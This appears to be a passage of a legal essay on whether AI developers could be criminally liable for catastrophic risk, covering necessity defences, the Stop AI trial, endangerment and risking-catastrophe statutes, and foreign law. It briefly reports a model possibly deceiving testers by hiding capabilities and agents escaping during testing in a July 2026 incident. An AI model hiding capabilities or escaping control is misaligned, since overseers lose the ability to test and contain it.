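Compliance with regulations helps the defence but does not settle the case. Under the American Law Institute's *Restatement (Second) of Torts*, an influential summary of civil law, a defendant who obeyed a safety statute can still be negligent if a reasonable person would have done more. Criminal courts have no obvious reason to treat compliance as a complete defence either, although it makes a gross deviation harder to prove. A developer that had only filed the required reports would have a weaker argument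 than one whose regulator had examined the model and approved its release.

A company's published safety framework, which some disclosure statutes now require, raises a similar problem. If a company broke its own framework to meet a launch date, a prosecutor would have strong evidence that it knew of a precaution and did not take it. If the company followed the framework, the jury would still have to decide whether the framework was adequate.

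Häggström thinks these frameworks cannot do what developers need them to do. Testers can try only a small fraction of the situations a model will meet after release, and a capable model might deceive them by hiding what it can do. He also notes that testing is a kind of deployment, since testers have to run the model before they know whether it is safe. In the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, for example, OpenAI's agents escaped while the company was testing them. A defence lawyer would reply that imperfect tests are better than none, and that an executive who used the best available methods did not grossly deviate from the expected standard of conduct. This reply is weaker if the executive knew that the tests could not detect the danger, and weaker still if she could have waited for better ones.

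### The argument that someone else would build it

Developers sometimes argue that it would be pointless to stop because a rival would build the same technology. As a legal justification, the argument has three steps:

1. Someone will build very powerful AI whether or not this company does.
2. This company is more careful than its rivals, so the total risk is lower if it takes part.
3. Taking part is justified if it lowers the total risk, even though the company's own work is dangerous.

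To justify the risk, a developer must argue not only that others would build AI anyway, but also that its own participation makes people safer. In June 2025, in remarks quoted by Soares and Yudkowsky, Elon Musk said he had realised that AI was "happening whether I do it or not" and that he would "rather be a participant" than a spectator. He also thought AI would most likely turn out well. But a preference for taking part does not make anyone safer.

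The second step can work on paper. Suppose two careless companies are racing to build superintelligence and are equally likely to win. Whichever wins has a 30% chance of causing a catastrophe. A more careful company, whose system would carry a risk of only 10%, is deciding whether to join. If it does, each of the three has a one in three chance of winning, and the total risk is:

(1/3 × 10%) + (2/3 × 30%) ≈ 23.3%

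The risk remains 30% if the careful company stays out and falls by almost seven percentage points if it joins. If the catastrophe is human extinction, that reduction is equivalent to saving about 530 million lives on average. These numbers are invented, and different assumptions would change the answer.

| Change to the example | Total risk if the company joins | Total risk if it stays out |
|---|---|---|
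| None | 23.3% | 30% |
| A faster race adds 5 points to every company's risk | 28.3% | 30% |
| A faster race adds 10 points to every company's risk | 33.3% | 30% |
| The company is no more careful than its rivals | 30% | 30% |
| There is a one in three chance that nobody builds it if the company stays out | 23.3% | 20% |

A prosecutor would first attack the company's opinion of its own carefulness. Every company in the race can say that it is safer than the others, and they cannot all be right. In Häggström's short history of the major developers, people who worried about a careless developer kept responding by starting a new company. DeepMind's founders wanted to create superintelligence for the benefit of humanity. OpenAI's founders had similar ideals but distrusted DeepMind, and distrust of OpenAI later led to the creation of Anthropic and xAI.

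Each new company may also have sped up the race by competing for customers, researchers and investment. In the example, joining stops being worthwhile if the faster race adds more than about 6.7 percentage points to every company's risk. Nobody can measure that effect precisely. The company's leaders have a strong financial reason to believe it is small, so others should not simply take their word for it, even if they are sincere.

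Häggström accepts that fear of rivals helps explain what developers do, but not that it excuses them. He compares their behaviour to always choosing the selfish option in a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by acting selfishly but all would do better if they cooperated.

Soares and Yudkowsky reject the second step. They believe that everyone will die if anyone builds superintelligence, so both the 10% and the 30% in the example should be close to 100%. A careful company would then achieve nothing by winning, and might bring the disaster forward. They also distrust the claim that American companies must hurry because China would otherwise win. They point out that OpenAI's founders did not give this reason at the start, and argue that anyone who thought both outcomes would be terrible should at least have raised the idea of an international treaty.

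Some developers have called for everyone to slow down. Musk and several other executives supported a moratorium in March 2023, and *Can AI tolerate a disruptive democracy?* (Holdo, 2026) counts the chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI among those who think AI development has accelerated out of control. A company that would stop if its rivals did, and lobbies for rules to make them stop, is acting as though it believes that others would build the technology anyway. This makes the defence more credible, especially if the company has supported specific rules that would restrict its own work.

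The same calls can help the prosecution, because a company that asks the whole industry to slow down evidently thinks the current pace is dangerous. OpenAI's training pause in September 2026 also suggests that a leading developer can stop alone for a while without immediately losing its place. The company could answer that a short pause to add safeguards is very different from leaving the field.

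Another objection is that criminal courts do not normally excuse someone because another person was ready to do the same thing. A hired killer cannot defend himself by showing that his client had a second killer waiting. The developer's argument is stronger, because it claims to have reduced the danger rather than merely not increased it. But suppose the van driver says that if she had refused the delivery, her employer would have sent a colleague with even worse brakes. Jurors would want to know why she didn't report both vans to the police. A developer would face a similar question about whether it could have warned regulators or worked on safety without building a dangerous model.

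Because the prosecution has the burden of proof, the developer's argument about rivals may succeed even if it is wrong, provided a thoughtful person could have believed it on the evidence available. An executive whose records show that she compared the risks of building the technology with those of staying out, and took objections seriously, would be in a better position than one who first mentioned rivals after her arrest.

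### The choice-of-evils defence

The choice-of-evils defence, also called necessity, allows a person to break the law to prevent something worse. Under section 3.02 of the *Model Penal Code*, the defendant must have believed that the conduct was necessary to avoid a harm, and that harm must in fact be greater than the one the offence is meant to prevent. A sincere belief that the conduct was necessary is enough, with some exceptions, but a sincere belief about which harm is greater is not. The defence is unavailable if the legislature has plainly ruled it out.

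Against a charge of recklessness, a necessity defence largely repeats the question of whether the risk was justified. Which argument the developer chooses can still matter, because the burden of proof may differ. In California, for example, the defendant has to prove necessity on the civil standard. If the offence requires an unjustifiable risk, the prosecution must prove that the risk was unjustifiable, so a developer there would do better to deny it than to plead necessity. Necessity would be more useful against a charge with no such requirement, such as breaking a law that banned certain training runs.

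A defendant who caused the emergency may lose the defence. Suppose the van's brakes fail on the hill and the driver swerves into one pedestrian to avoid a crowd. Swerving was the right choice, but she had to swerve only because she had recklessly taken a van with bad brakes down a steep street. Under section 3.02(2), she cannot use the defence against a charge for which recklessness is enough, although she could still use it against a charge that requires purpose or knowledge.

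This rule could be a serious problem for a developer that cites the danger from its rivals as a defense. If the company recklessly helped to start or accelerate the race, it cannot use the race to justify what it did next. The court would have to look back at earlier decisions, perhaps including the decision to found the company. California's standard jury instruction is stricter in one respect, because the defendant must not have substantially contributed to the emergency, even without recklessness. A company that joined late, when others were already far ahead, would have a better argument under either rule.

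### The Stop AI prosecution

Protesters have already tried to use the danger of AI as a defence in a criminal court. Stop AI is a small group in the San Francisco Bay Area that wants a permanent ban on AI development. Before a trial planned for January 2025 over its blockades, it announced that two of its members would plead necessity because OpenAI was building something that "could kill everyone".

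The blockade that led to a conviction took place on Saturday, 22 February 2025, when OpenAI's offices were closed. According to KQED's *OpenAI Critic Arrested for SF Protest Ahead of Activist Group's Criminal Trial* (2025), Guido Reichstadter claimed a "right of necessity" to stop an imminent threat, then put a steel chain through the front door handles of the company's headquarters. The San Francisco District Attorney's *Jury Convicts Woman of Trespassing and Interfering with Business After Chaining Doors* (2026) reports that police told the protesters they could continue on the public sidewalk a few feet away. They refused, and officers cut the chain.

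Prosecutors charged Reichstadter, Sam Kirchner and Wynd Kaufmyn, a retired computer science teacher. All three admitted blockading OpenAI's headquarters, so the main issue was why they did it. In November 2025, someone from the defence team served Altman with a subpoena while he was on stage at a San Francisco theatre. Reichstadter wanted him to testify that he was "consciously endangering the existence of humanity". Gazetteer SF's *A Stop AI activist is standing trial after blockading OpenAI HQ* (2026) reports that the court quashed the subpoena in December. It adds that Kaufmyn, the first of the group to stand trial in San Francisco, hoped to reissue it if the judge allowed the necessity defence. She cited Altman's remark that the worst case for AI was "lights out for all of us" as one of her reasons for the blockade.

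California courts make this defence difficult for protesters. In April 2026, shortly before Kaufmyn's conviction, a state appeals court rejected it in *People v. Hsiung*, a case about animal rights activists who trespassed to remove animals. Duane Morris' *California Court of Appeal Rejects “Necessity Defense” in Animal Rights Trespass Case* (2026) reports that the court required an emergency, a threat of physical harm and the lack of a legal alternative. The activists had planned their actions well in advance, which undermined their claim of an emergency.

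Kaufmyn's case had similar weaknesses. She told reporters in November 2025 that she believed there was a credible risk of human extinction within one to three years, but courts usually require a more immediate emergency. Protesters also have legal alternatives, such as campaigning and lobbying. Chaining the doors of an empty office for part of a Saturday seems unlikely to have prevented a catastrophe, even if the danger was as she described.

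A court can accept that a danger is real and still reject a necessity defence. CTV News' *Judge rejects 'necessity defence' from B.C. climate activists charged in disruptive protests* describes a Canadian judge who had "no doubt" that climate change was an existential threat to life, but found that two protesters failed at least two of the three legal tests, which require imminent danger, no reasonable legal alternative, and harm in proportion to the harm avoided. In California in 1985, a judge refused to let 11 opponents of nuclear weapons plead necessity for blocking buses full of defence contractors, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Nuclear-Weapons Protesters Lose Bid to Use Special Defense* (1985). Judges occasionally allow defendants to present the defence, as one in Washington State did for a pastor charged over a climate protest, according to Legal Newsline's *Focus switches to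 climate activist pastor allowed to present necessity defense*.

The jury convicted Kaufmyn on all four misdemeanour counts: interfering with a business, trespassing with intent to interfere with one, unlawful assembly and refusing to disperse. Her lawyer, Rose Mishaan, said Judge Michael Begert later dismissed the business interference count because of First Amendment issues, according to Gazetteer SF's *Stop AI protestor sentenced to jail, hopes to reconnect with Rafael Mandelman* (2026). Kaufmyn received 14 days in jail, of which she expected to serve seven, and an order to stay at least 20 yards from OpenAI's headquarters. Democracy Now! (2026) describes her as probably the first person jailed for protesting against AI development.

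It is less clear how the court dealt with necessity. Neither the district attorney's announcement nor Gazetteer SF's account of the verdict mentions a ruling on the defence. The jury did hear from Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist who has long warned about AI. An Israeli report, ynet's *הראשונה בעולם": בת 69 מחתה נגד בינה מלאכותית* (2026), describes the jurors as unconvinced that fear of AI justified breaking the law, which suggests that they considered the defendant's reasons in some form. But jurors don't give reasons for a general guilty verdict. They may have thought the danger was exaggerated, or they may have believed all of Russell's evidence and decided that she should have protested on the sidewalk.

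NTD's *OpenAI Trial Disallows Testimony on AI Extinction Scenarios* (2026) reports that in Musk's civil case against OpenAI, by contrast, the federal judge told lawyers in April that Russell could not discuss extinction or catastrophe when he testified for Musk. Extinction was largely irrelevant to that dispute between former business partners, but a recklessness trial over a catastrophic risk would be hard to decide without such evidence.

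According to Holdo, the physicist Max Tegmark called Kaufmyn's trial farcical because a 69-year-old woman went to jail for a non-violent protest while AI executives who warn that their future products may cause extinction did not. His complaint is understandable, but a recklessness case against an executive would be much harder to prove than the case against Kaufmyn, in which prosecutors could show the jury a chain, a lock and her refusal to move.

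## Endangerment offences that require no injury

Manslaughter, the most familiar crime of recklessness, requires a death. An endangerment offence is complete as soon as someone is put at risk, so a prosecutor could in principle charge a developer over a dangerous model before it killed anyone. This matters for the risk of human extinction because criminal law could help only beforehand, while there were still people to enforce it.

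Prosecutors also do not have to trace a death to one company's decision. But they must usually still prove recklessness, which is just as hard for these offences. Legislatures tend to treat endangerment as a minor crime, and in several states a developer convicted of endangering all of humanity would face the same maximum sentence as someone who endangered one person.

### The general offences

Section 211.2 of the *Model Penal Code* makes it a misdemeanour to engage recklessly in conduct that "places or may place" another person in danger of death or serious bodily injury. Before the code, legislatures mostly dealt with dangers one at a time. The Hawaii State Legislature notes that its earlier laws covered spreading dangerous diseases, storing explosives in populated areas and releasing dangerous animals. With the general offence, legislatures no longer needed to pass a new law for each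 dangerous instrument, which helps a prosecutor bringing a case over the danger from an AI model.

More than two thirds of American states have some version of this offence, according to *Causing or Risking Climate Catastrophe* (Regunberg, Braman and Arkush, 2025), an essay about prosecuting oil companies. The differences in wording would matter a great deal to an AI developer.

| Law | Danger the prosecution must prove | Fault | Grade |
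|---|---|---|---|
| *Model Penal Code* 211.2 | Actual or possible danger of death or serious injury | Recklessness | Misdemeanour |
| New York 120.20 | Substantial risk of serious physical injury | Recklessness | Misdemeanour |
| New York 120.25 | Grave risk of death | Recklessness with depraved indifference to human life | Felony |
| Texas 22.05 | Imminent danger of serious bodily injury | Recklessness | Misdemeanour |
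| Arizona 13-1201 | Substantial risk of imminent death or physical injury | Recklessness | Felony if the risk is of imminent death, otherwise a misdemeanour |
| Florida 784.05 | Exposure to personal injury | Culpable negligence | Misdemeanour |

The Pennsylvania General Assembly's *Recklessly endangering another person* copies the words "may place". Pennsylvania courts have read them narrowly, although they seem to cover conduct that only might have been dangerous. In *Commonwealth v. Trowbridge* (1978), an appeals court held that pointing an unloaded gun at someone was not enough, because the offence requires actual danger and not just the appearance of it. A developer whose model turned out to be unable to hurt anyone could rely on that case.

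New York has two grades of reckless endangerment. The lesser one, section 120.20, covers conduct that creates a substantial risk of serious physical injury. *Charging Big Oil Companies/CEOs with Reckless Endangerment* (2024), a memo by Public Citizen and Fair and Just Prosecution, urges prosecutors to investigate oil companies and points out that New York has charged companies with this offence. One was the John Galt Corporation, a demolition contractor at a condemned Manhattan skyscraper where a fire killed two firefighters in 2007. A judge acquitted the company of manslaughter but convicted it of the lesser endangerment offence.

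The more serious grade is a class D felony, according to the New York State Senate's *Reckless endangerment in the first degree*. It requires a grave risk of death, but even the gravest risk is not enough under the official jury instruction, New York Courts' *Reckless Endangerment in the First Degree* (2012). The defendant must also have shown depraved indifference, meaning that he did not care whether anyone came to harm. In a case described in New York Appellate Digest's *“Depraved Indifference” Standard Not Met*, a man had unprotected sex without telling his partner that he had HIV, and the court found the evidence of depraved indifference legally insufficient.

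An AI executive's public warnings would therefore help the prosecution prove the misdemeanour, because they are evidence that she knew about the danger. They would also make the more serious charge harder to prove, because someone who gives interviews about human extinction and pays for a large safety team does not seem indifferent to the risk. A prosecutor could try to show that her public concern was insincere, but it would be simpler to charge the misdemeanour.

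Florida's offence is unusual because it covers "culpable negligence". The state's standard jury instructions allow a conviction if the defendant reasonably should have known that the conduct was likely to cause death or great bodily injury. That makes awareness easier to prove, but "likely" may require a higher probability than "substantial" does elsewhere. The maximum sentence when nobody is hurt is 60 days in jail. This may be why Florida's attorney general has relied on a different, more serious theory in his criminal inquiry into OpenAI, which concerns a shooting.

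### California and federal law

California has no general reckless endangerment statute. Its prosecutors use narrower offences, such as reckless driving, child endangerment and firing a gun with gross negligence. Section 387 of the state's Penal Code is a little closer to a general statute. It punishes companies and managers who know of a serious concealed danger in a product or workplace and fail to report it, but only if the danger falls under a regulator's authority. Prosecutors would find it hard to argue that a danger was concealed if the company had described it in a published system card.

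This gap matters because many leading developers are based in California. A state can normally prosecute only if some part of the offence happens on its territory. Pennsylvania could reasonably argue that releasing a model to people in Pennsylvania endangered them there. Its case would be weaker for a training run in another state, unless it could show that the run itself endangered Pennsylvanians.

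Federal law has no general endangerment offence either. Some federal environmental laws punish a person who knowingly puts others in imminent danger of death or serious injury, but only in connection with pollutants or hazardous waste. The federal definition of domestic terrorism covers acts "dangerous to human life", but only if they are already crimes and appear intended to intimidate civilians or influence a government by certain means. A company that secretly built an AI system its staff thought could cause human extinction would not meet that test if they wanted only to be first to market and not to hurt anyone. On some federal land, such as military bases, federal prosecutors can charge offences under the surrounding state's law, so a developer's liability there would again depend on state law.

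### Risking catastrophe

Section 220.2 of the *Model Penal Code* also covers catastrophes. It is a felony to cause one by explosion, fire, flood, avalanche, the collapse of a building, or the release of poison gas, radioactive material or another destructive force or substance. The list ends with "any other means of causing potentially widespread injury or damage". Recklessly creating a risk of catastrophe by one of these means is a misdemeanour, even if no catastrophe follows.

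Pennsylvania adopted nearly the same words in section 3302 of its criminal code but made risking a catastrophe a felony. In *Commonwealth v. Scatena* (1985), the Supreme Court of Pennsylvania applied the offence to men who had dumped hundreds of thousands of gallons of industrial waste down a borehole, and the waste had reached the Susquehanna River. The men objected that no expert had testified about how toxic the waste was. The court answered that nobody needs an expert to see that a driver who speeds a full school bus through a red light has risked a catastrophe, even if by luck he hits nothing. According to ELR's case summary, *Commonwealth v. Scatena* (1985), it also made no difference that the government had contained much of the pollution.

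A court might not dispense with expert evidence so easily in a case against an AI developer. Jurors can recognise the danger of a bus hitting a lorry or a river covered with waste from bank to bank without an expert's help, but whether a particular model could help someone start an epidemic is a technical question on which specialists disagree. The point about containment is more useful to prosecutors, because a company that released a dangerous model could not escape liability just because someone else shut it down in time.

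Pennsylvania courts have also had to decide how large a disaster must be. In cases collected by Regunberg and his co-authors, the courts upheld convictions of a pilot who flew over heavily populated areas for several hours after taking alcohol and Valium, and of a man who ran a methamphetamine laboratory in his apartment. They rejected a charge over marijuana growing in an otherwise empty, freestanding house, because a fire there was unlikely to spread. They also found that a fire at a single home, caused by acetone stored near a heater, was too small. An AI disaster on the scale developers describe would easily be large enough, but a chatbot that endangered one user would probably not count.

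New Jersey's version does not depend on the means used. Under the New Jersey Revised Statutes' *Causing or risking widespread injury or damage* (2024), anyone who recklessly creates a risk of widespread injury or damage commits a crime. The definition covers serious injury to five or more people, and damage to five or more homes or to a building that would normally hold at least 25 people. New Jersey Courts' *Recklessly Risking Widespread Injury or Damage* (2005), the state's model jury charge, lists only two elements, the risk and the recklessness, so a prosecutor would not have to argue about whether software is a destructive force.

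Five people is a low threshold for a disaster, but it may still exclude many of the harms for which people have sued AI companies. The statute does not specify whether five separate suicides over a year would count, or whether the five people must be hurt in one event. In *State v. Hunter*, a 1984 case about an attack on a police officer, a New Jersey appeals court said that the offence dealt with "quite another problem" from violence against a particular person. This suggests courts might read it as a law about disasters and be reluctant to count separate harms together.

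Other states' laws are less helpful. The *Maine Revised Statutes* cover the release of a virus, a toxin or another force or substance that is "dangerous to human life and difficult to confine". An AI agent that has copied itself to other people's computers is difficult to confine, but a judge might not consider it a force or a substance. The offence also requires an actual catastrophe, with at least ten people dead or seriously hurt or substantial damage to property.

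### The collapse of Pier 34

The leading case on what counts as a "means" is *Commonwealth of Pennsylvania v. Eli Karetny* (Castille, 2005), a Pennsylvania Supreme Court decision about a nightclub on a pier in Philadelphia. The facts below come from evidence that the court had to read in the prosecution's favour.

Eli Karetny and Michael Asbell leased Pier 34 on the Delaware River and ran several businesses there. After part of the pier collapsed in 1994, they repaired that part but ignored advice to survey the rest. In November 1995, an engineer told them that the pier "wants to fall over", and his group recommended rebuilding it completely. They thought this too expensive and chose to have it stabilised instead. In December, they stopped monitoring the pier because of the cost. By May 1999, it had moved about an inch and a half. When the same engineer again recommended monitoring, Asbell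 replied that it would not uncover anything he did not already know.

On the morning of 18 May 2000, Karetny called in Jess Tyson, who had long experience in marine construction. Tyson found that the pier had moved about eight inches in two days. He warned the men that it would probably collapse between eight and nine that night, as the tide went out. Karetny had employees cover the openings in the deck with steel plates and a rug, and put large flowerpots on top so that nobody would walk there. The nightclub opened that evening, with two promoted parties scheduled. At about eight o'clock, the pier fell into the river, killing three young women and injuring 43 others.

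Prosecutors charged both men with involuntary manslaughter, reckless endangerment, risking a catastrophe, failing to prevent a catastrophe, and conspiracy. The trial judge found enough evidence of recklessness but dismissed the charge of risking a catastrophe because the men had not used any of the forces or substances listed in the statute. An appeals court agreed, reasoning that the men had ignored the pier's age and the natural forces acting on it but had done nothing to make it collapse.

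The supreme court reinstated the charge. It held that a means does not have to be on the statute's list or dangerous in itself, as long as it could cause a catastrophe in the case at hand. The statute also requires the defendant to "employ" the means, and the court accepted that knowingly disregarding the danger might not be enough on its own. But the men had also kept promoting the club, opened it to the public and hidden the cracks, and a jury could treat all of this together as employing a dangerous means.

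Soteropoulos (2005) reported in *Felonies restored in pier collapse* that the reinstated felonies carried up to 14 years in prison. The ruling that reinstated them sent the defendants to trial but did not decide whether they were guilty. It also came after the pier had collapsed, although the offence does not require a disaster.

### Whether an AI model is a "means"

Under *Karetny*, a Pennsylvania court could treat an AI model as a means of causing widespread injury if the model was actually capable of it. The court in that case looked at the setting, since a pier is ordinarily safe but becomes dangerous when it is left to rot and filled with people. A model is also harmless in some settings and dangerous in others. The word "employ" seems easier to satisfy for a developer than for the two defendants in *Karetny*, because they neglected an existing structure, while a developer builds the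 model, switches it on and sells access to it.

The defence could point out that everything on the statutory list is physical, whereas a model produces text or computer commands that somebody or something else has to turn into an injury. Under the rule of *ejusdem generis*, a general phrase at the end of a list covers only things of the same kind as the items before it. Karetny and Asbell relied on this rule and lost. But their means was a collapsing structure, and the list already included the collapse of a building, so the court did not have to read the general phrase very broadly.

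Concealment is another difference. Justice Ronald Castille, who wrote the opinion, stressed that the men had kept Tyson's warning to themselves and put up no signs. AI executives have warned the world about their technology on television and before Congress. An executive could argue that this is the opposite of hiding a crack under a rug, and she would probably be right on a charge that depended on concealment. But her warning protects people much less than a sign at the nightclub would have, because a guest who read the sign could go home, while people cannot avoid an engineered epidemic by declining to use the model that helped to start it.

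### Training, internal use and public release

Prosecutors would need to choose which act to charge. A van with no brakes endangers nobody while it is parked in a locked garage, and a company that trains a model in isolation can argue that it endangers nobody either, because it can still test the finished model, add safeguards or delete it. Charging the training would also raise a problem of proof, since developers often do not know what a model will be able to do until they have trained it.

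The garage comparison fails if the model can act during training or testing. A laboratory that handles a live virus creates a risk before it sells anything, and the risk depends on the quality of its containment. A charge over training would be much more plausible if staff had reported that the model could reach the internet and the company had continued without fixing the problem.

The public record is most specific about internal use. The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face followed earlier signs of trouble, but the target was a software platform, and most endangerment offences require danger to a person's life or body. New Jersey's definition covers damage, but only to homes and other occupied buildings. Pennsylvania's phrase "widespread injury or damage" has no such limit. A prosecutor there could argue that agents capable of wrecking thousands of companies' computer systems risked a catastrophe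 even if nobody was likely to be hurt. That argument would be new, because Pennsylvania courts have mostly applied the law to physical dangers.

Public release most resembles opening the nightclub. The company invites the public to use its model, profits from that use and may have engineers' reports in its files. If those reports showed that the model gave real help to people trying to make a pathogen, and the company released it without effective safeguards, a charge would at least fit the wording of the Pennsylvania or New Jersey statute. The company could reply that any harm would depend on a criminal misusing the model. That defence is stronger against a charge over a death, where causation is an element, than against a charge of creating a risk. If the company knew that some customers would try to misuse the model, their likely behaviour is part of the risk it created.

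Some developers publish a model's weights, the numerical values needed to run it, for anyone to download. This makes the release harder to defend in one respect, because the developer cannot withdraw the model if it later proves dangerous. A developer that keeps control of the model can shut off access, so the same defect may create a smaller risk.

### Imminence and victims nobody can name

The Texas and Arizona offences both require imminence. In *Devine v. State* (1989), a robbery case, Texas's highest criminal court took "imminent" to mean near at hand and held that a threat of later harm was not enough. A forecast that AI may kill everyone within ten years would fail that test. Texas law matters here because SpaceX, one of the five companies in the nonprofits' lawsuit, has its headquarters there.

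Arizona's statute requires a risk of imminent death or injury, while Texas's requires imminent danger. A person locked in a room with a time bomb is arguably in danger as soon as the door closes, even if the timer has a month to run. A Texas prosecutor could similarly argue that an AI system puts people in imminent danger once it has escaped human control and nobody knows how to stop it. Courts may not accept such a fine distinction, and it would not help the prosecutor against a company whose model was still under control.

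Model Penal Code § 211.2 and the New York, Pennsylvania and New Jersey offences do not use the word "imminent". Under these provisions, a delay between the conduct and the harm mainly affects the size of the risk. If there is enough time to notice and correct a fault, fewer people are likely to die.

Prosecutors may also have to identify who was in danger, because the statutes refer to "another person". This wording could raise the same problem as in the case of Isidore Griego, the Colorado drunk driver. Public Citizen and Fair and Just Prosecution conclude that New York's endangerment law covers a risk to people in general. This is less of a problem for the catastrophe offences, which are meant to protect crowds. For example, the drunk pilot in Pennsylvania did not have to threaten any particular person on the ground.

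### Fair notice, vagueness and lenity

A criminal law is unconstitutionally vague if ordinary people cannot tell what it forbids, or if it leaves the police and prosecutors free to pick their targets. The phrase "any other means of causing potentially widespread injury" could be challenged on these grounds. In *Johnson v. United States* (2015), the US Supreme Court struck down part of a federal sentencing law that made judges estimate how risky the "ordinary case" of a crime was. But the court said that it did not doubt laws that apply a phrase such as "substantial risk" to what a defendant actually did, as endangerment statutes do. These statutes are also fairer because prosecutors must prove that the defendant knew of the risk.

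Courts can apply a generally clear law in a way that a defendant could not have foreseen. In *Bouie v. City of Columbia* (1964), two Black students held a sit-in at a drugstore in South Carolina. The state's trespass law applied to people who entered after being told to keep out, but the state court upheld their convictions for staying after the manager asked them to leave. The US Supreme Court reversed, because nobody reading the law at the time could have expected that interpretation.

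An AI executive would argue that her position is much the same. Governments have bought her company's products and encouraged it to grow, and no court has called model training a way of risking a catastrophe. Her warnings about extinction would not fully answer this argument, because they show that she knew of the danger but not that she knew the work might be a crime. A prosecutor could cite Karetny's case, which gave notice in Pennsylvania in 2005 that the listed means were only examples. Her claim of surprise would be stronger in a state without such a ruling.

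A defendant may also benefit from the rule of lenity, under which courts resolve real ambiguity in a criminal statute in the defendant's favour. Karetny and Asbell invoked it, but the court thought the language "could not be clearer". Several states have weakened or abandoned the rule. By statute, the traditional rule of strict construction does not apply to New York's Penal Law or to the criminal codes of Texas and Arizona. Florida has kept lenity, so a court there would resolve doubt about what "exposes another person" means in a developer's favour.

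### The climate cases that nobody has brought

No American prosecutor has tested these offences against an industry whose products might cause a global disaster. The nearest attempt is the campaign to prosecute oil companies over climate change, which has so far led to essays and memos but no charges. Regunberg and his two colleagues argue that the companies knew for decades what their products would do, much as Karetny and Asbell knew about the pier. Two of the three work for Public Citizen, one of the four nonprofits suing AI developers in San Francisco, and the group might well try the same criminal theory on AI.

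The Allegheny Front's *Climate change attorneys say a Pa. statute could be used to prosecute* reports that several lawyers thought it would be hard to interest prosecutors. It also reports that more than 2,000 climate-related cases had been filed across the country and that none cited a criminal statute. E&E News' *‘Climate homicide’ architects pitch theory to prosecutors* quotes a lawyer named Brightbill, who objects that nobody can trace a company's emissions to a particular storm. His objection concerns homicide and is weaker against a charge of creating a risk, but a defence team would still make a similar argument about one company's share of a danger to which many companies contribute.

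AI developers are better placed than oil companies in some ways and worse placed in others. The oil companies allegedly spent millions hiding the danger, which makes them more like the men with the flowerpots. But climate change is already killing people, and scientists have measured each company's contribution to it. To convict an AI developer of risking a catastrophe, a prosecutor would have to prove a danger that nobody has yet seen, under a law that judges have applied in cases involving rivers and burning buildings. The prosecution's most useful comparison may be a bridge built with substandard steel, because courts already understand that careless work on a structure can endanger people before it collapses.

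### The drunk-driving comparison

In *Sam Altman is Driving Drunk, Let Him Face the Consequences* (Baker, 2026), the American economist Dean Baker argues that AI companies that continue testing without proper safeguards should be treated like drunk drivers. Drinking is well known to make a crash much more likely, and people go to jail for driving drunk. Baker thinks executives would be more careful if they expected to spend much of their lives in prison after a disaster.

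The comparison between AI development and drunk driving is right in one important respect, because police do not have to wait for a drunk driver to hit someone. But drunk driving is a separate offence with its own rules. In most American states, a driver with a blood alcohol level of 0.08% or more is guilty however safely she thinks she is driving, so the prosecutor does not have to prove that she created a substantial risk or knew about it. Decades of crash records support that limit, and no comparable test exists for AI models. A prosecutor must therefore charge an AI executive with general endangerment and prove both that the risk was substantial and that the executive knew about it.

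A driver's drunkenness also benefits no one else, and the driver could take a taxi. AI developers can at least argue that their risky activity has benefits. Baker's point is stronger when he limits it to testing without safeguards, because a company can often add safeguards and keep most of the benefit. When it can, omitting them is more like driving drunk than like driving in general.

Baker asks readers to set aside the extinction warnings and consider smaller disasters, such as an AI system that hacks a city's traffic lights and causes fatal crashes, or one that falsifies the results of a drug trial. He considers each of these very unlikely but thinks there are so many possible disasters that a serious one will probably happen soon. That may be a good argument for regulation, but it is an awkward basis for a criminal charge because a prosecutor would need to show which of these dangers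 the executive knew about. Most of his proposed penalties would also come after the harm, when it no longer matters much that an endangerment offence requires no injury.

He gives the warnings more weight in *The Big Whine* (Baker, 2026), written earlier the same month. He writes that executives who truly believe their products could do catastrophic harm should shut their companies down. He compares them with a fertiliser company that announces that its product causes cancer and keeps shipping it. But the fertiliser in his example is already known to be deadly, while the executives are talking mostly about systems that may come later.

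### France, Canada and England

France has a general endangerment offence, but it is narrow. Article 223-1 of the Penal Code punishes a person who directly exposes others to an immediate risk of death or permanent disability by deliberately breaking a specific safety duty. The duty must come from a statute or regulation, so a general failure to be careful is not enough. The maximum sentence is one year in prison and a fine of €15,000. An executive's estimate of the chance of extinction would matter much less under this article than the existence of a rule that specifies exactly what developers must do. The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable models to assess and reduce systemic risks, but a French court might find that duty too general. The immediate-risk requirement would be another obstacle.

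Under section 180 of Canada's Criminal Code, a person commits common nuisance by doing something unlawful, or failing in a legal duty, and thereby endangering the lives, safety or health of the public. The maximum sentence is two years. In *R v Thornton* (1993), the Supreme Court of Canada upheld the conviction of a man who had donated blood while knowing that he was HIV positive. The Red Cross detected the infection and nobody received the blood. The case shows that Canadian prosecutors can act even when other people's precautions have prevented any injury. But Thornton had broken a legal duty to take care when giving blood, and a developer would also need to have broken a legal duty.

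English law looks the most promising for a prosecutor. Section 78 of the Police, Crime, Sentencing and Courts Act 2022 replaced the common-law crime of public nuisance with a statutory one. It covers an act that creates a risk of serious harm to the public or a section of it, if the person intends that result or is reckless about it. Serious harm includes death, injury, and damage to property. The risk does not have to be imminent, and the act does not have to involve a listed dangerous means or break another law. Recklessness in English law does not require a substantial risk. The maximum sentence is ten years. A defendant has a defence if they prove a reasonable excuse.

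Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London, so these differences could matter in practice. The defence would argue that Parliament was thinking of blocked roads when it passed the section, and that a court should not use it to decide whether a whole industry may continue. The section's best-known use has been against climate protesters. In July 2024, a court jailed five Just Stop Oil activists for four to five years for conspiring to block the M25, the motorway around London, and the Court of Appeal shortened their sentences the following year.

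## Homicide charges after a death

If an AI system contributes to someone's death, prosecutors can consider homicide charges, which carry much longer sentences than endangerment. They must then prove that the defendant's conduct caused the death. In many AI cases, this would be at least as hard as proving what an executive knew, because a user or the system itself would have done something between the defendant's conduct and the death.

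### Three grades of unintended killing

Under the *Model Penal Code*, an unintended killing can be any of three offences. States use different names and sentences, but most grade the offences by seriousness in a similar way.

| Offence | Fault | Maximum sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Murder, 210.2 | Recklessness showing extreme indifference to the value of human life | Life |
| Manslaughter, 210.3 | Recklessness | Ten years |
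| Negligent homicide, 210.4 | Criminal negligence | Five years |

The van driver could be guilty of manslaughter if she takes the steep hill despite the mechanic's warning and kills a pedestrian. If she never noticed the warning light, the charge would be negligent homicide. If she knew the brakes were almost gone and drove at a crowded school crossing to win a bet, a jury could convict her of murder, even if she hoped to miss everyone.

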